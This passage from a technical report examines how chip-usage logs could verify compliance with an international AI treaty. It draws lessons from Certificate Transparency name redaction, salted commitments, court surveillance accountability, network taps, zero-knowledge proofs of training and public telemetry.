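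The penalty for being caught depends on what the other side can still take away. The United States can threaten a country that relies on American chips, and The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions and other measures on governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The threat of a chip embargo is weaker against China because the United States has already restricted the best chips. According to The Standard, Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centers was close to zero. An agreement could restore some of that trade, which China would then lose if it were caught cheating.

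The gain may be the hardest number to estimate. A state that expected a secret model to bring a decisive military advantage might value it at 1,000, and even certain detection with a loss of 500 would not deter it. But a state may also cheat because it fears its rival is already cheating. Records that the rival could not easily fake would reduce that fear, and so lower the gain the state expects from its own secret run.

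## From 2025: what a public chip log could show and who could check it

Records of chip use can reassure a rival only if someone outside the data center can check them. But the data center's owner wants to reveal as little as possible about its models and customers, and a state will also want to hide military work. Certificate Transparency faced a milder version of this conflict because companies wanted to keep the names of their private servers secret.

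### The attempt to hide host names

A bank may have a server called payroll.staff.bank.example that only its employees use. If a CA logs the server's certificate, attackers can use the name to help map the bank's network.

In April 2014 the designers of CT's second version proposed name redaction, which would let a CA hide part of a name in the log. At first they replaced each hidden part with a question mark, so a bank's server might appear as ?.?.bank.example. The bank would still see that someone had obtained a certificate under its domain.

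Google had to decide how much of a domain name Chrome would let CAs hide. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, rejected unlimited redaction because monitors would learn nothing from an entry for *.?.com. One compromise he proposed would have allowed ?.staff.bank.example but not ?.bank.example. The shorter form could stand for the bank's main website or its mail server, which different teams often run. If the mail team ordered a certificate and the CA issued one for the website instead, the bank might not notice. Laurie suggested leaving the choice to domain owners, who could ask a CA to revoke any certificate that hid too much.

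Symantec had to log all its certificates from June 2016, and it offered customers redacted certificates without waiting for an agreement. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Name Redaction* (2016) had explained in May that Chrome's policy did not count redacted receipts. Chrome 53 therefore refused to open a Chase Bank website that used one of these certificates. In *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*, Ayer found redacted certificates on other sites that were probably public, including some belonging to Amazon, FedEx and Siemens. These companies had little reason to hide the names, which supported Sleevi's worry that customers would choose redaction by default.

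The designers also tried replacing the hidden labels with hashes. An owner who saw an unexpected entry could hash the names of her own servers until one matched, but anyone else could guess names and check them the same way. Manger (2016) pointed out that if a company used eight-digit customer numbers as server names, an attacker could hash all 100 million possibilities in seconds. He supported adding a salt, a random number that the finished certificate would contain but the log would not. In *trans*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, Messeri reviewed four designs and reported that CAs and browser makers were both unhappy.

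None of the designs settled what a domain owner should do about a redacted certificate she didn't recognise. She would have to ask the CA for the full version, but if the customer who ordered it could refuse, so could an attacker who had ordered it fraudulently. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* adds that the secrecy was fragile, because anyone who came across the full certificate could submit it to a log, which would keep it permanently. The IETF's working group removed redaction from version 2.0. Stradling and Messeri continued it in a separate draft, which expired without becoming a standard.

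### Salted hashes of chip records

Redaction failed in Certificate Transparency largely because readers needed the information it hid. A chip log would have the same problem, and its information would be much more sensitive. Owners could instead publish cryptographic commitments to their records and later open selected ones for an inspector.

A plain hash would not protect a predictable record, because an attacker could hash every possible record and look for a match. Suppose each entry is the hash of a line that gives a chip's number, the week, its active hours and its operations to the nearest 10¹⁸. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most about 6 × 10²⁰ in a week, so there are 606 possible operation counts. With 169 possible whole numbers of hours, that makes about 100,000 combinations, which a laptop can hash in under a second. For a million chips, the attacker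 needs about 10¹¹ hashes, which takes less than two minutes at a billion hashes a second.

A secret 256-bit salt in each record makes this guessing infeasible, since there are about 10⁷⁷ possible salts. The owner stores the salt and gives it to the inspector along with the record. If the owner loses the salt, nobody can check the commitment. The rules would have to treat a lost salt as a missing record. Otherwise, an owner could avoid inspection of a record by discarding its salt.

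Hashes of model weights need salts as well. Although nobody can guess a secret model's weights, anyone can download an openly published model, hash its weights and search the log for chips that ran it. Without salts, identical hashes would also reveal that several chips held the same data. A fresh salt for each entry makes the hashes look unrelated.

The number and timing of entries can still reveal what a company is doing. Suppose chips report only when they are working, and 20,000 of one company's chips start reporting on 1 March and stop 90 days later. Without opening any commitments, a competitor can infer a possible training run of up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and expect a new model soon.

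If the log required an entry of the same length from every chip every hour, even when idle, it could hide this pattern, but it would still reveal how many chips the company has. Mozilla similarly pointed out that redaction would not help manufacturers that wanted to conceal how many devices they had shipped, because it would hide the devices' names but leave the number of certificates unchanged.

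### Secret surveillance orders

American courts face a comparable conflict over electronic surveillance. They often keep surveillance orders secret so that suspects don't find out, and forbid technology companies to tell the users affected. The public then can't tell how often officials use these powers or whether they stay within the law. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents and tests a system in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions. They also publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An agency could use one to prove that its request to a company was consistent with a judge's order.

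The courts can also publish totals without revealing the individual figures. Suppose three judges have approved 4, 7 and 2 orders. The first judge splits 4 into three random-looking numbers, say 31, −45 and 18. She keeps one and sends one to each colleague. The others do the same with their figures. Each judge then announces the sum of the three numbers she holds. The three sums add up to 13, but no judge has learned another's figure. Frankle and colleagues arranged such calculations to follow the hierarchy of the courts and found them fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

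Chip owners could use the same method to publish an industry's total computing without revealing each company's share, though Frankle and colleagues did not write about chips. False records would be harder to detect in a chip log than in the court system. A surveillance order normally involves a judge, an agency and a company, so one party's false account may conflict with another's. A company that trains a model on its own chips may be the only party that knows what it ran, so it could invent a record and then prove that all its later statements were consistent with that record.

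### Replacing the domain owner's knowledge

Only a domain's owner can say for certain which of its certificates are legitimate, as the IETF's *State of Redaction*, a set of slides from 2017, also assumes. For a chip, the only party with comparable knowledge is the owner, whose honesty is in question. Outsiders would need other evidence of what to expect:

| Evidence | What outsiders could compare with the log | Cheating they would miss |
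|---|---|---|
| A registry of chips | The list of chips that should report | Chips that were never on the list |
| A required entry in every period | Gaps in a listed chip's entries | A false entry that arrives on time |
| Workloads declared in advance | The job that the owner promised to run | A false declaration that nobody tests |
| Power readings | The electricity that the declared work should need | Forbidden work that uses as much power as permitted work |
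| Random challenges | Stored data that must match earlier commitments | Work on equipment that nobody monitors |

The registry has to come first, because the others are of little use against a data center that nobody knows about. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the same institute as Cankaya's draft, also begins with tracking advanced chips, through inspections or technical means. Even an international registry would probably be limited to data centers. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would likely face severe political obstacles.

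If chips are required to report, a missing entry can reveal a problem. In a CT log, it is normal for an hour to pass without a new entry for a particular bank, because banks don't need new certificates that often. But if a registry lists a million chips and only 999,940 report, any reader can identify the 60 that didn't. Some of them will be broken. If 5% of chips fail each year, a million chips will have about 137 failures a day, and an owner could claim that a few secretly used chips were among them. Inspectors would therefore need to see broken chips before removing them from the registry.

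Power readings can expose a false report of idleness. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. If the owner reports that 4,000 are busy, all 10,000 together should draw 3.4 megawatts. A reading of 7 megawatts, after subtracting the power used by cooling and other equipment, would mean that every chip was busy. But the reading would not show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

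A computer could compare the registry with the log without interpreting the records, so the number of entries need not overwhelm human readers. A million chips reporting hourly would make 24 million entries a day. One of Cloudflare's certificate logs received about 6 million write requests a day in 2025, about a quarter of that number. At 500 bytes each, the chip entries would total 12 gigabytes a day, or 4.4 terabytes a year. This is manageable, though a worldwide log would be several times larger.

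Each data center could instead put its chips' records in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. A hundred data centers with 10,000 chips each would publish 2,400 roots a day. An inclusion proof for one chip would need at most 14 hashes. If every registered chip had a fixed position, as in Laurie and Kasper's sparse tree, an inspector could also check whether a chip's record was missing. The public could no longer tell whether records were missing, though, because a root alone doesn't show whether any positions are empty.

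### Hashes taken from the network

Cankaya rejects totals of operations as the main evidence for a treaty between rival states. Inspectors can learn little from a total about whether a model was on a permitted list or whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose. The draft, dated June 2026, instead proposes collecting evidence that identifies each piece of AI work and lets inspectors re-run it later.

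It also rejects trusting a vendor's chips to report on themselves. A manufacturer may be unable to keep out a foreign government or resist its own government. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only how they treated the silicon during manufacture, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

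Each state would therefore rely on processors from its own supply chain and compare their results with the other state's. Both would need to trust only parts simple enough to inspect, such as a fiber splitter, which copies a light signal where two strands of glass meet. For a group of chips that answers users' requests, the process would work as follows:

1. A network tap on the cable into the group copies all the data passing in and out, including requests and answers, and hashes it in small batches.
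2. The tap sends only signed hashes to the verifying state. A splitter gives the owner an identical copy, so that it can recompute the hashes and make sure the tap is not leaking secrets.
3. The owner keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and records what each part contains.
4. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
5. The owner loads the data into a sealed inspection room inside its own data center. The room contains at least three separate sets of computers: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
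6. All three check the hashes, re-run the work and apply the agreed rules. They release a result only if they agree.

If the owner can't produce matching data, it fails the inspection. If it disables the taps, the verifier notices that the hashes have stopped. As with Shavit's chip inspections, inspectors need to check only a sample. If 0.1% of the stored data came from forbidden work that they would recognise, 3,000 random challenges would give them a 95% chance of catching the owner. They could also re-examine old data as detection software improved, so a cheat would have to evade future software as well.

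Taps on a data center's outside connections work better for monitoring the use of finished models than for monitoring training, because chips exchange huge amounts of data over fast internal links during training. Cankaya would either draw the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster or tap those internal links, probably by sampling. The owner might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through power lines. The draft's goal is to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second, since preventing them completely would be far harder.

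Chrome could safely treat a flipped bit in DigiCert's log as if it were deliberate, but Cankaya warns that a treaty would soon collapse if states treated every bug as cheating. The draft recommends that states agree in advance on how to investigate faults.

The design is still a draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to find its weaknesses. The communication link to the verifier and its protection are among the unfinished parts. The taps might also sign the roots of a growing hash tree, so that the owner couldn't drop hashes on the way. A signed root would be similar to a CT tree head, but the hashes would go to the other state, not to the public. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, which covers the taps in more detail, leaves open which uses of AI to permit and how to tell whether the declared work complies.

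### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the sealed room. The developer would prove that certain secret weights and inputs led to a stated result, and the verifier's equipment would never handle the secrets. The main obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one data-center chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

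Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), try to avoid this cost by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of a run. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment:

h = H(H(s) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(W₀))

Here s describes the model and training procedure, R(data) is the Merkle root of the training data, and R(W₀) is the root of the starting weights. At every step the developer publishes further roots that cover the intermediate calculations. Taps hash the traffic between the machines, so the developer can't claim calculations that the machines never ran.

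An auditor then picks a step and some numbers within it. The developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers follow from the committed weights and data. If at least 1% of a step's numbers are wrong, 4,605 random checks have only about one chance in 10²⁰ of missing them all. The proofs also carry a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the number of operations up to step t, f(t) is the number in that step, and F_max is the limit the developer declared at the start. A developer could use this to prove it had stayed under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without revealing the model's design.

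Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would put the roots on a public ledger. Their design is the closest of the recent ones to a public log, but it would miss any run that a developer never committed to.

They estimate that the scheme would add $2 million to $10 million to a training run costing $100 million. Most of this would pay for making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding and therefore the final hash. The developer would also need to store recent weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from 100 training steps would take up 81 terabytes.

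The estimates don't come from a working system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype to take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover three common cases: models that use only part of their weights for each word, training by reinforcement learning, and runs across several data centers.

The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. The paper states that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million or more parameters. This seems to conflict with the paper's own description of an earlier system that proved a fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion. The authors may mean a proof of the chips' actual arithmetic, because earlier systems first converted the numbers to a simpler format. They acknowledge that they would have to rethink the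 protocol if they can't solve this problem.

### Open readings from public clusters

Another proposal from 2026 would start with measurements that today's chips provide. Publicly funded computing centers would publish their chips' power use, temperature and clock speed, with labels stating what the chips were doing. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, would be a natural first participant. Researchers used it to train Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public, so the records would reveal fewer trade secrets.

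Outsiders could use the labelled readings to learn what training looks like. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on readings taken once a second. If the operator was honest, it could classify chips as training a model or not with 98.2% accuracy. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings, and could alter them or replay old ones.

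Satellite navigation offers a precedent for this kind of public monitoring. After the European Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, volunteers built a network of receivers that publicly tracks its satellites. They could do this because Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. Outsiders cannot see a data center's readings, however, unless the owner releases them, and the owner may have a reason to fake them, which Galileo's operators did not.

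Voluntary participants are also likely to be the ones that worry rivals least. Published readings from Alps would show little about a secret run elsewhere, but they would let researchers test detection methods and try to defeat them before a treaty depended on them.

### Public, committed or confidential records

Fully public records would allow the widest scrutiny. A small country or a journalist could add up a developer's operations and compare the total with a legal limit, without asking a regulator for access. But this would seriously harm owners, because competitors could follow their research almost as it happened, and thieves or foreign spies would learn which data center held the newest model. Owners would have more reason to keep chips off the registry. Publishing records after a year or two would protect some commercial secrets, but outsiders would find violations too late to stop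 them.

Showing the records only to inspectors would protect owners best and may be the only arrangement that rival states would accept. But outsiders would have to trust the inspectors' competence and independence. eMudhra's auditors, for example, missed its guessable keys, which an outsider found in its public certificates. An owner reporting to several regulators could also give each a different record, and they wouldn't know unless they compared records.

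Public commitments would address that last weakness. Every regulator would have to receive a record that matched the same published hash, and witnesses could make sure everyone saw the same hashes in the log. If an owner and a friendly inspector rewrote an old record, a later inspector could discover the change. With a public registry and an entry for every chip, anyone could also check that all listed chips had reported. But the public would learn nothing about what the chips had done, and nobody could tell a false record from a true one in the log until an inspector opened it.

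For private companies, public commitments combined with confidential inspections seem the best compromise. They add some protection against corrupt or careless inspectors and, if reporting times are fixed, reveal little beyond the number of chips. Governments may consider even that number too sensitive. They could instead share a private log and each act as a witness to it, which would prevent any government from changing the log's history unnoticed. Everyone else would have to rely on those governments to report what they found.
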